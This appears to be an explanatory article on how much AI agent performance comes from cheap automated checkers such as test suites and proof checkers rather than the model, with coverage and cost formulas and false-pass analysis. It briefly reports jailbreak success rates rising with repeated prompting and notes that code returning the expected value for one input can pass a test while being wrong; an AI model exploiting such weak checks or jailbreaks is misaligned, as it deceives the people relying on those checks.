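# Which AI agent capabilities depend on cheap automated oracles rather than on the model

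## Models, agents and automated oracles

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and responding to their output. For some tasks, another program can check the work. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its programming language, a test suite runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones, and a proof checker checks a formal proof line by line. Software testers call this kind of check an oracle. An automated oracle is a program that decides, without human help, whether a candidate meets a stated condition. A candidate is one attempted result, such as a program, a proof or an input file.

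An agent with an automated oracle can make many attempts and keep whatever passes, so it is hard to tell from a success how good the model is. When an agent repairs a bug or speeds up an algorithm, part of the credit belongs to the model that wrote the winning candidate and part to the oracle that rejected the others. Control over the model does a good deal to limit a dangerous capability that depends mostly on the model, but if the capability depends mostly on a cheap oracle, anyone with that oracle and a middling model may already have it.

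### The parts of the system

The model reads a description of the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a candidate solution or the next step towards one. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and model together.

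The agent acts on an environment, such as a folder of code, a database or a simulated network. The oracle examines the candidate or the state of that environment, and should not rely on the model's account of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the database contains a reservation.

The last part is a rule for choosing what to try next. The simplest rule is to start afresh every time. Another is to show the model its failed attempt and the error message, and a more elaborate one is to keep the best candidates and ask the model for variations on them. All of these are forms of search, which means producing many candidates and using the oracle's results to keep, discard or improve them.

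AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, has all five parts in one loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is the oracle. The scaffold puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and the model writes a modification. The system compiles the new code and the evaluator scores it. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, and the ranking preserves some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one family of solutions.

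The search rule can matter a good deal even when the model and evaluators stay the same. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, ran one open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, under different search rules. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full method to reach the same result. With 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve.

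### The oracle problem

The word "oracle" comes from software testing. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In a 1981 passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense reproduces, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output. It did not have to be a program, and could be a table, hand-calculated values, simulated results or an informal description of requirements.

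The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing what the right output is. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle can accept that answer only if it has the rule that a century year is a leap year only when it is divisible by 400. Anyone can look that rule up, but for most real programs nobody has worked out the right answers in advance, and people write some programs because they do not know the answer. For decades, testers have had tools that generate inputs automatically, but as Barr and colleagues observe, those tools do not determine whether the program handled the inputs correctly.

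Their survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, concerns specified oracles, which check behaviour against a formal statement of what the program should do. Another 245 deal with derived oracles, which use some other artefact as the standard: an earlier version of the program, a second program by a different team, or a known relation between outputs (if a program computes powers of *e*, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1). Implicit oracles, with 76 publications, rely on general knowledge that holds for nearly all software, above all that a crash is a fault. The remaining 56 cover ways to reduce the effort when a person has to judge.

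Implicit oracles are the easiest to obtain because nobody has to know what the program is for. The same crash detector works on a video player and a web server. A tester counts a crash as a failure of the program, but when an agent hunts for bugs, the candidate is the input file, and it passes if it crashes the program. When an agent writes code, the candidate is the program, as it is for the tester, and the tests are the oracle.

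A language model can write an oracle, for instance by turning documentation into checks, or act as the oracle by judging the output directly. Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, just over half reach a verdict without any specification. They recommend asking what one could cite to defend a verdict, because one check may rest on a written requirement while another that looks identical rests on the model's guess. If the model is the only authority, replacing it also replaces the oracle, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

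### What makes an oracle useful

Cost and speed come first because they determine how many attempts a given budget allows. Anthropic describes checks written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based judges can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human judges set the standard but are slow and very expensive. Programs that check work also differ in cost. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay on software security, contrasts theorem proving, which offers near-certainty, with running the code, which is much easier to set up and cheaper on large systems.

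An oracle can err by accepting a wrong candidate (a false pass) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparing an oracle *D* with an imaginary oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything correct (*G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*)). They note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. An oracle that uses a program's current behaviour as its standard will falsely pass every bug already in the program. False rejections occur in well-known benchmarks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that a test could look for a script at a file path that the instructions never mentioned, so an agent could fail despite following them.

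Oracles also differ in how much they reveal. Some return only pass or fail, while others return a score or an error message that names the failing line. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,140 Python problems and up to ten rounds of revision with different kinds of feedback. With compiler messages alone, GPT-4 solved 46.0 percent of the problems, the same as on its first attempt. Adding critiques from a second model raised this to 89.7 percent, but the second model could see the correct solution, so it provided much more than an oracle does.

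A more precise verdict is not always more useful to the model. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), an AlphaEvolve-style search produced similar results when it hid the scores from the model but still used them to select the best programs. The paper's explanation is that a score shows how well a program did but not why, and that the model learns from the good examples selected for it.

Repeated attempts also depend on whether a failed one can be undone. Barr and colleagues use the term "reliable reset" for an action that returns a system to its starting state. A reset lets every attempt begin under the same conditions. Without one, each mistake changes the environment for later attempts, and some mistakes end the search.

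Sudoku has a nearly ideal oracle. A few lines of code can confirm that a grid matches the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit once. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second and is always correct, and a wrong grid can be erased without consequence. But the checker can't solve a puzzle by itself. There are so many ways to fill the empty squares that random guessing would practically never finish, so something else has to propose sensible grids.

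When a programmer has turned a bug report into a failing test, an agent can edit the code, rerun the test within seconds or minutes, read the error message, and undo the edit if it made things worse. A wrong fix can still pass, because code that merely returns the expected value for that one input will satisfy the test. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, guards against some damage to other code by requiring that a repair fix the failing tests without breaking the others.

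No such check exists for the quality of an essay's argument. A program can count the words and flag misspellings, but Anthropic notes that even experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive. A model can grade an essay quickly, though people have to grade a sample too before anyone knows the model's error rate. A writer can easily discard a draft but can't repeat a reader's first reaction to the published essay.

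### Two comparisons

One can test how far a capability depends on an oracle by removing the oracle while keeping the model, or by swapping the model while keeping the oracle. If performance collapses without the oracle but barely changes with a different model, the capability depends on the oracle. The opposite pattern suggests that it depends on the model. Some of Han and colleagues' results allow both comparisons. The models are several generations old, but the pattern is easy to see. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

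| Model | One attempt, no feedback | With some of the tests | With all of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 41.6 | 45.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 32.9 | 39.9 | 47.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.8 | 22.9 | 23.0 |

Reading along a row keeps the model and varies the oracle. Reading down a column does the reverse. Qwen1.5-72B with all the tests slightly outperforms GPT-4 without any, so an oracle can indeed lift a weaker model past a stronger one. CodeLlama-7B gains almost nothing from the same tests. (The first column allows a single attempt and the others up to ten revisions, so the gains include the benefit of extra tries. For GPT-4 that benefit was probably small, given that ten rounds with compiler messages alone added nothing.)

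The table also shows why the oracle's share has no single value. The score rises by 48.7 points from CodeLlama-7B without tests to GPT-4 with all of them. If the tests are added first, they contribute 1.2 points and the change of model contributes 47.5. If the model is changed first, that change contributes 24.2 points and the tests contribute 24.5. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the stronger model gains more from the oracle. Most real results are mixed in this way, so the question becomes one of degree.

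Feedback can make the choice of model matter less or more, depending on the task. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive attempts in which the model saw detailed feedback on each failure. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, feedback shrank the gap between the best and worst of seven models from 33.3 points to 6.7. On the programming benchmark HumanEval Pro, it widened the gap among four models from 10.8 points to 51.7. The samples are small, at 30 and 40 tasks, but both shifts are large.

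"Removing the oracle" is also ambiguous, because an oracle both selects candidates and gives the model feedback, and an experimenter can remove either function alone. Yen and colleagues removed only the feedback, and a checker still decided whether any of the five independent attempts had succeeded. An experiment in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), where models propose patterns that occur in the two games, also removed only the feedback. With the amount of text held roughly equal and the acceptance checks left in place, three of four models had higher average scores with feedback than with independent proposals. The averages come from only three short runs each, so the differences between models are tentative.

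*Position* (2026) describes agents that revise themselves as they gain experience. The system normally selects revisions by verifying each one before adopting it. When the researchers removed four components one at a time, removing verification did the most harm. Yet the system without verification still outperformed the same models with no revisions, so the models' diagnosis and planning were evidently useful even when unchecked.

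A fuller design crosses the two comparisons. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks in a single scaffold, once telling the model after each attempt whether the submission was correct and once only acknowledging it. How much the feedback on correctness helped varied by benchmark.

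## Why many attempts plus a reliable oracle can make up for a weaker model

Take the simplest search rule, in which the model starts afresh every time. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of being correct, whatever happened in the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, is what remains:

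coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time reaches a coverage of 18 percent with 10 attempts, 64 percent with 50 and 87 percent with 100. With 26 attempts it is more likely to have solved the task than a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time and tries once. Nearly all of its candidates are wrong, but that does no harm if a reliable oracle throws them out. (False passes, which the next section covers, spoil this.)

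### The cost of a success

With an oracle, the search can stop at the first candidate that passes. Let *N* be the average number of attempts this takes. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the search is back where it started, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*. Solving for *N* gives 1/*p*. If each attempt costs *a* and each check costs *c*, then on average

cost per verified success = (*a* + *c*) / *p*

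*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare language models. It has no separate term for checks, but a checking fee fits among the outside charges it adds to the cost of an attempt. The ratio is infinite when *p* is zero.

An invented example shows how much depends on *c*.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 40% |
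| Price of an attempt | $0.10 | $5 |
| Average attempts per success | 50 | 2.5 |
| Cost per success, free checks | $5 | $12.50 |
| Cost per success, $20 checks | $1,005 | $62.50 |

When checks are free, the weak model is cheaper, even though it fails 49 times for every success. If a person has to check each candidate at $20 per check, the weak model's 50 attempts still cost only $5, but the checks cost $1,000. The strong model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 16 cents. As checks get more expensive, the price of the attempts matters less, and the weak model's total cost approaches 20 times the strong model's because it needs 20 times as many checks.

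The chance of success matters just as much as the price, and it varies by task. Erol and colleagues found that a correct two-digit addition cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for schools, the order reversed, at $2.85 for o1 and $15.33 for Llama. (Both figures allow a human expert to take over where that is cheaper.)

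### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the case for repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*, using models that are now old. They ran up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports with test suites, they stopped at 250 because each attempt was a session of browsing and editing code. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 percent, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much stronger models.

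Five attempts per issue, rather than 250, were enough for DeepSeek to beat those models on price. Within the same scaffold, those five attempts solved 29.6 percent of issues for a total of $10.80. One attempt per issue solved 26.7 percent for $51 with Claude and 24.0 percent for $39 with GPT-4o. That is about 12 cents per solved issue for DeepSeek and 64 cents for Claude. These prices leave out the tests, which are cheap to run. If someone had needed to check every candidate by hand, a price of just four cents per check would have made Claude cheaper per solved issue.

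Very weak models also gained from repeated attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Gemma-2B, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop, raised its coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) from 0.02 percent to 7.1 percent on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. At equal computation, Llama-3-8B had higher coverage than the 70B version on three benchmarks, but the 70B model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

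### Why real curves are flatter

DeepSeek needed 250 attempts per issue to reach 56 percent coverage on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts would have given 58 percent if every issue had the same 15.9 percent chance of success per attempt.

Differences in difficulty between tasks explain most of the gap. On a benchmark where the average chance of success per attempt is 10 percent, ten attempts solve 65 percent of the tasks if every task has exactly that chance. If half the tasks have a 20 percent chance and the other half have none, ten attempts solve only 45 percent. Extra attempts are largely wasted on the easy tasks and entirely wasted on the impossible ones. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general rule that putting the average *p* into the formula gives an upper limit on coverage, and that real coverage falls below this limit whenever difficulty varies.

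Differences in difficulty between tasks also make attempts look correlated. If one attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds, the task is probably easy and the next attempt will probably succeed too. Bay and Yearick put this correlation at 0.4 to 0.6 in Brown and colleagues' mathematics data. They also tested 500 problems that a small Llama model had attempted 256 times in each of five sessions, and found that the dependence beyond shared difficulty was close to zero (0.0007). The formula therefore works well for a single task and one model with fixed settings, but gives wrong results when applied to a benchmark average.

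*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of the resulting curve. On each task the failure rate falls exponentially, so a fixed number of extra attempts halves it. Across a benchmark, the average failure rate often falls only as a power law, roughly in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ, where *k* is the number of attempts and *b* is a constant. If *b* is 0.5, each halving takes four times as many attempts. The average falls more slowly because, once the easier tasks are solved, the remaining failures come from a tail of very hard tasks with a tiny chance of success per attempt. Without that tail, the power law doesn't appear. In tests of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, every prompt eventually worked on one Llama model, and the success rate rose faster than a power law would allow.

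A model may have no chance of solving some tasks. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks blind spots. If 20 percent of tasks are blind spots for a model, its coverage can never exceed 80 percent. Brown and colleagues found apparent blind spots when they ran eight Pythia models on CodeContests. None solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

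Ten thousand failures don't prove that *p* is exactly zero. With a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt, all 10,000 attempts would fail more than a third of the time. If a model gives at least some probability to every possible text, *p* is never exactly zero for a task whose solution is text. But in practice a one-in-a-billion chance is as bad as none, because at 10 cents an attempt a success would cost $100 million on average. More attempts won't help in that case, but a different model or better information in the prompt might.

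### Finding the correct candidate without an oracle

Higher coverage improves performance only if something picks out the correct candidate. Brown and colleagues had no automatic checker that a user could run for their two sets of mathematics problems, so they tried the usual substitutes: a majority vote over the final answers, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. The best of the three substitutes rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, which at 10,000 attempts was 57 points below what a perfect oracle would have achieved.

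Voting levels off because it converges on the model's most common answer. If a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. When the errors are scattered, a correct answer that turns up only 20 percent of the time can still win. With the small Llama model, Bay and Yearick found that voting levelled off at 45 percent after about 64 attempts, while coverage climbed to 88 percent. A reward model can choose a less common answer, but its accuracy is limited by how well it ranks the candidates.

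Sunkaraneni and colleagues show why more sampling can't solve the problem of selecting a good answer. If 99 of a hundred possible answers are good and nothing marks the bad one, almost every attempt produces a good answer, so coverage is excellent. But further attempts don't reveal which answer is bad. Selection needs information from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or a judge who knows something about the task.

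Their main theorem is more encouraging, because that information can be weak. Suppose a judge comparing a correct candidate with a wrong one prefers the correct one slightly more than half the time. If the judge repeats the comparison independently and the majority decides, the chance of picking a wrong candidate shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. If each vote is right 55 percent of the time, the majority of 101 votes is right about 84 percent of the time. The total chance of failure is then at most the chance that no candidate was correct plus this selection error.

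The argument depends heavily on the assumption that repeated votes are independent. A judge that misreads a bug report will tend to misread it again, in which case more votes only reinforce the mistake. In the paper's own software experiment, the share of solved tasks was 76.2 percent with three votes per comparison and 75.9 percent with fifteen.

That experiment used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. One attempt solved 67.0 percent. Among eight attempts there was at least one correct repair for 79.0 percent of the tasks. Model judges, which never saw the benchmark's hidden tests, chose a correct repair for 76.4 percent, so they recovered 78 percent of the available gain. This is a much better result than the 2024 plateau, and it came without an oracle. It also matched the 76.4 percent that Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, had scored. The small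 model was no cheaper, however: eight attempts plus judging cost somewhat over $1 per task, against a reported $1.05 for Claude. (The two runs differed in other ways too, so the prices are only a rough guide.)

Of the tasks still unsolved, 89 percent had no correct repair among the eight attempts, so even a perfect oracle could not have helped. Eight more attempts raised coverage by only 0.2 points, or one task. Some of these failures may reflect very hard tasks rather than blind spots, but the distinction matters little to anyone paying for attempts.

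Sunkaraneni and colleagues also used a simpler judging procedure to compare four models. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, and the first column is the average over the eight attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts, model judges | Eight attempts, perfect oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
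| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8 | 67.1 | 76.6 |

With one attempt, the best model scores 14.6 points higher than the worst. With eight attempts and a perfect oracle, the gap shrinks to 4.4 points. When model judges replace the oracle, the gap is 14.7 points, about the same as with one attempt. On these tasks, extra attempts closed most of the gap between models, but only when a reliable oracle checked the results.

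Judges can choose better when they have more information. In a separate run with Qwen3.6-27B, the judge first saw only the bug report and the proposed repairs, and the system solved 67.0 percent of the tasks. When the judge could also look through the rest of the code, the system solved 69.6 percent, and the share of the available gain it recovered rose from 24 to 40 percent. The candidates were the same in both cases, so coverage stayed at 79.2 percent. Even with access to the code, the judge was only slightly better than guessing. It preferred the correct repair 59 percent of the time, up from 54, with ties counted as half.

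Where an automated oracle exists, judges mostly add expense without improving results. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, the first attempt succeeded 59.5 percent of the time. Judges and a simple plan-checking program each raised this to 99.0 percent over five attempts, but the version with judges used six times as much text. On CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence containing certain words, letting judges choose lowered the success rate from 80.5 to 73.0 percent.

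### Search guided by error messages and scores

In all these experiments the attempts were independent, so *p* was the same for every attempt. If the oracle returns an error message or a score, the model can use it in the next attempt, which may then be more likely to succeed. *Compile to Compress* (2026) compared proofs that a model wrote directly in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, with proofs that it revised after reading the compiler's output. For most problems the two sets of proofs differed by more than chance would explain, and revision led to proofs that direct attempts were unlikely to produce. Feedback may therefore let a model solve some tasks that would be blind spots for independent attempts.

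Revision is worthwhile only if it solves more problems than fresh attempts would on the same budget. *OProver* (2026), a theorem-proving system, proved 11.3 percent of a set of Putnam competition problems with compiler feedback and 7.0 percent without it. But the version without feedback stopped after its first round, so it also had fewer tries. A fairer test held the total number of attempts fixed and varied how many went into revising each proof. Longer chains of revision kept helping up to 16 rounds on most benchmarks, but the best length on the Putnam problems was about eight, because longer chains left too few fresh starts.

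*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) compares repairing failed proof steps with sampling more candidates, taking running time into account. Its prover builds a Lean proof step by step, and when Lean rejects a step, a second model reads the error message and tries to repair it. With the same number of fresh candidates per step, repair raised the share of theorems proved by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points, but it took extra time. Five candidates per step with one repair each proved 33.5 percent of the theorems in an average of 192 seconds, while eight candidates without repair proved 34.8 percent in 201 seconds. In similar running time, repair therefore helped about as much as the extra candidates.

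In programming, whether revising works better than starting afresh depends on the model. *CUDABeaver* (2026) gave seven models five tries at debugging code for Nvidia's graphics chips. Four did better by revising, by up to 9.9 points, two did better by starting afresh, and for one it made no difference. Yen and colleagues noticed that models differ partly because some resubmit the same answer unchanged, and others fix the reported error but break something that had worked. The model's familiarity with the programming language also matters. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), feedback beat independent attempts on graphics-chip code, but in a compiler's internal language that the models knew poorly, the share of working programs fell as the feedback went on.

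Revisiting earlier answers does not by itself help a model. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asked models to answer 30 AIME problems repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view but no outside check. They did worse than with independent attempts, and worse still when asked to find their own mistakes rather than just give another answer. This suggests that when revision works, it is because of the oracle's feedback.

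Scores can also decide which candidate the search builds on, as in AlphaEvolve. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests about the simplest version of this. It keeps the best program so far, asks the model for many variations on it, and replaces it whenever a variation scores at least as well. On the 26-circle packing problem, where the goal is to maximize the total radius, this worked clearly better than generating the same number of variations on the original program. With open models of 20 to 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, the method slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on that problem and on another posed by Paul Erdős. The circle-packing result took about 7,000 candidates and under five hours on eight GPUs.

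More elaborate ways of using the scores may add little. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that, at equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat the elaborate systems in every setting. This is hard to reconcile with CodeEvolve, where the full search rule did better than a plain one. *Simple Baselines* also found that redefining the search space could improve results, and that simple and elaborate methods then did about equally well.

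Beck and colleagues' third problem, about sums and differences of sets of integers, fits that finding. Every method they tried levelled off at about 95 percent of AlphaEvolve's score, after some 38,000 candidates per run. The starting program searched only integers below 250, while the best known solutions are sparse sets whose integers can run into the millions. When they removed that program and told the model that the solution was sparse, the score rose to 99 percent. They had also switched to a different model and allowed each program more time to run, so those changes may explain part of the gain.

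## What happens when the oracle makes mistakes

If the oracle passes 5 percent of wrong candidates, most of what it passes from the weak model in the last section will be wrong. That model succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts, so out of 1,000 attempts, the oracle passes about 20 correct candidates and about 49 of the 980 wrong ones.

### The share of accepted candidates that are correct

Let *s* be the rate at which correct candidates pass and *f* the rate at which wrong ones do. An attempt is correct and passes with probability *ps*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Among the candidates that pass,

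share correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an oracle passes every correct candidate and 5 percent of wrong ones. If 2 percent of a model's candidates are correct, then 29 percent of those that pass will be correct. For a model whose candidates are correct 40 percent of the time, that share is 93 percent. The oracle is the same, so the whole difference comes from the models. To reach 93 percent, the weaker model would need an oracle that passed only 0.15 percent of wrong candidates.

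The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but whatever passes comes from the same mixture of correct and wrong candidates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct candidate after *k* attempts. It is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ, where *A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that an attempt passes. For the weak model this gives:

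| Attempts | Oracle without errors | Oracle with 5% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 28% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 29% |

With an error-free oracle, 26 attempts were enough for the weak model to overtake a single attempt by the strong one, but with this oracle no number of attempts is enough. The search looks more efficient because it stops after an average of 14.5 attempts instead of 50, but it usually stops at a wrong candidate.

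All this assumes independent attempts at a single task, with fixed values of *p*, *s* and *f*, and a user who can't tell the accepted candidates apart.

### Weak models and thin test suites

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with small test suites. The study treated the original tests as the oracle and much larger suites, which other researchers had later written for the same problems, as the truth. For each model, it collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem, and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A solution that also rounded them to integers passed the original tests because those tests contained only integers.

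Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the tests. For several models, even the passing solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor.

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that the false-pass rate *f* rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5 percent for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong solutions are nearly right. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the oracle, and a rate measured with one model may be badly wrong for another. A strong model's passing solutions are still more likely to be correct, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. If a weak model has *p* = 10 percent and *f* = 1.5 percent, 88 percent of the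 solutions that pass are correct. For a strong model with *p* = 90 percent and *f* = 31 percent, the share is 97 percent.

Stroebl and colleagues assume the oracle never rejects a correct solution, and they removed the problems where it did. They also assume the larger test suites catch every error. If those suites also miss some errors, the true ceilings are lower.

### When to stop trying

On a single task, a low ceiling is a reason to distrust the result but not to stop after a particular number of attempts, because each new attempt has the same prospects as the last. With a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the prospects get worse as attempts continue.

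Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct solution as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. If nothing passed within the limit on attempts, the score was 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

A simplified model of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 shows how an imperfect oracle makes later attempts less reliable. It treats 58 percent of problems as easy, with an 87 percent chance of success per attempt, and 42 percent as hard, with a 13 percent chance. The oracle passes every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that a solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84 percent of the time. By the second attempt, 83 percent of the remaining problems are hard, because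 most of the easy ones already have a passing solution. A solution that passes is then correct only 58 percent of the time, falling to 42 percent on the third attempt. If accepting a wrong solution is as harmful as accepting a correct one is beneficial, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

When the penalty for a false pass was low, the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for the largest Llama model tested, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The penalty depends on the use: a company that ships a subtle bug may suffer serious harm, whereas someone who can discover a false pass later and discard it loses little by continuing.

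### Oracles that return a score

Some oracles return a score, and the user chooses the pass mark. Raising the mark lets fewer wrong candidates through but usually rejects more correct ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *s*, the share of correct candidates accepted, against *f*, the share of wrong candidates accepted, for every possible mark.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve to analyse two methods. Resampling draws candidates until one reaches the pass mark. Best-of-N draws a fixed number and submits the one with the highest score. For resampling, the accuracy is again *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), with *s* and *f* read off the curve at the pass mark.

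A bigger budget can now improve accuracy, because the user can afford a stricter mark that few candidates reach. How far this goes depends on the ratio of *s* to *f* at the strictest marks, which is the slope *m* of the curve where it leaves the origin. As the mark rises, accuracy approaches

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 2 percent, a slope of 20 limits accuracy to 29 percent, as before, and a slope of 200 limits it to 80 percent. This limit disappears if some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one. A passing mark set between those correct candidates and the wrong ones then gives 100 percent accuracy, and the average number of attempts needed is finite.

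Best-of-N has the same limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts if the curve is concave, which roughly means that a stricter mark never worsens the ratio of *s* to *f*. Their theorems apply to one question at a time, with independent attempts and answers that are either right or wrong. In experiments on two full sets of mathematics problems, resampling was ahead at first, but best-of-N caught up as the number of attempts grew.

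Results from a few attempts are a poor guide to results from many, because the two depend on opposite ends of the curve. Dorner and colleagues used two Qwen models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, as judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was the same with both judges when there were few attempts, but differed noticeably when there were more.

An oracle's highest scores can also be less reliable than its other scores. Iyengar tested a score that combines the verdicts of many model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, submitting the highest-scoring answer gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy, compared with about 81 percent when the judges simply accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, submitting the highest-scoring answer gave about 43 percent, worse than asking a single judge once.

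Repeating the check helps only if it improves the ratio of *s* to *f*. Rerunning a test suite that always returns the same verdict doesn't help. Model judges vary, but a third of 11,015 wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine judgements improved the final results by up to 4.8 points.

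### Oracles with almost no false passes

If *f* is zero, everything that passes is correct, however weak the model. False rejections then only lengthen the search, which takes 1/(*ps*) attempts on average, so an oracle that rejects half the correct candidates doubles the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their ceiling for this reason. Sanitizers, which stop a program when it makes a hidden error such as an illegal memory access, also have an *f* close to zero.

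An imperfect oracle can still avoid the ceiling in practice. Iyengar proves that false passes reduce the chance of ending with a correct candidate by at most *k* × *f*, where *k* is the number of attempts and *f* is the rate at which the oracle passes wrong candidates. If it passes one wrong candidate in a million, the chance falls by at most one percentage point over 10,000 attempts. If it passes one in twenty, the bound reaches 100% at 20 attempts and no longer guarantees anything.

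How reliable the oracle has to be also depends on the model. Suppose the oracle accepts one in every thousand wrong candidates. If the model succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, 95 percent of accepted candidates are correct. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only 9 percent are correct. The very weak models that gain most from thousands of attempts therefore need the most reliable oracles.

### Correct candidates that fail

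False rejections do more damage when an agent makes few attempts. Iyengar studied an agent that repaired 32.5 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. When a model judge filtered those attempts at a fixed pass mark, the figure fell to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them.

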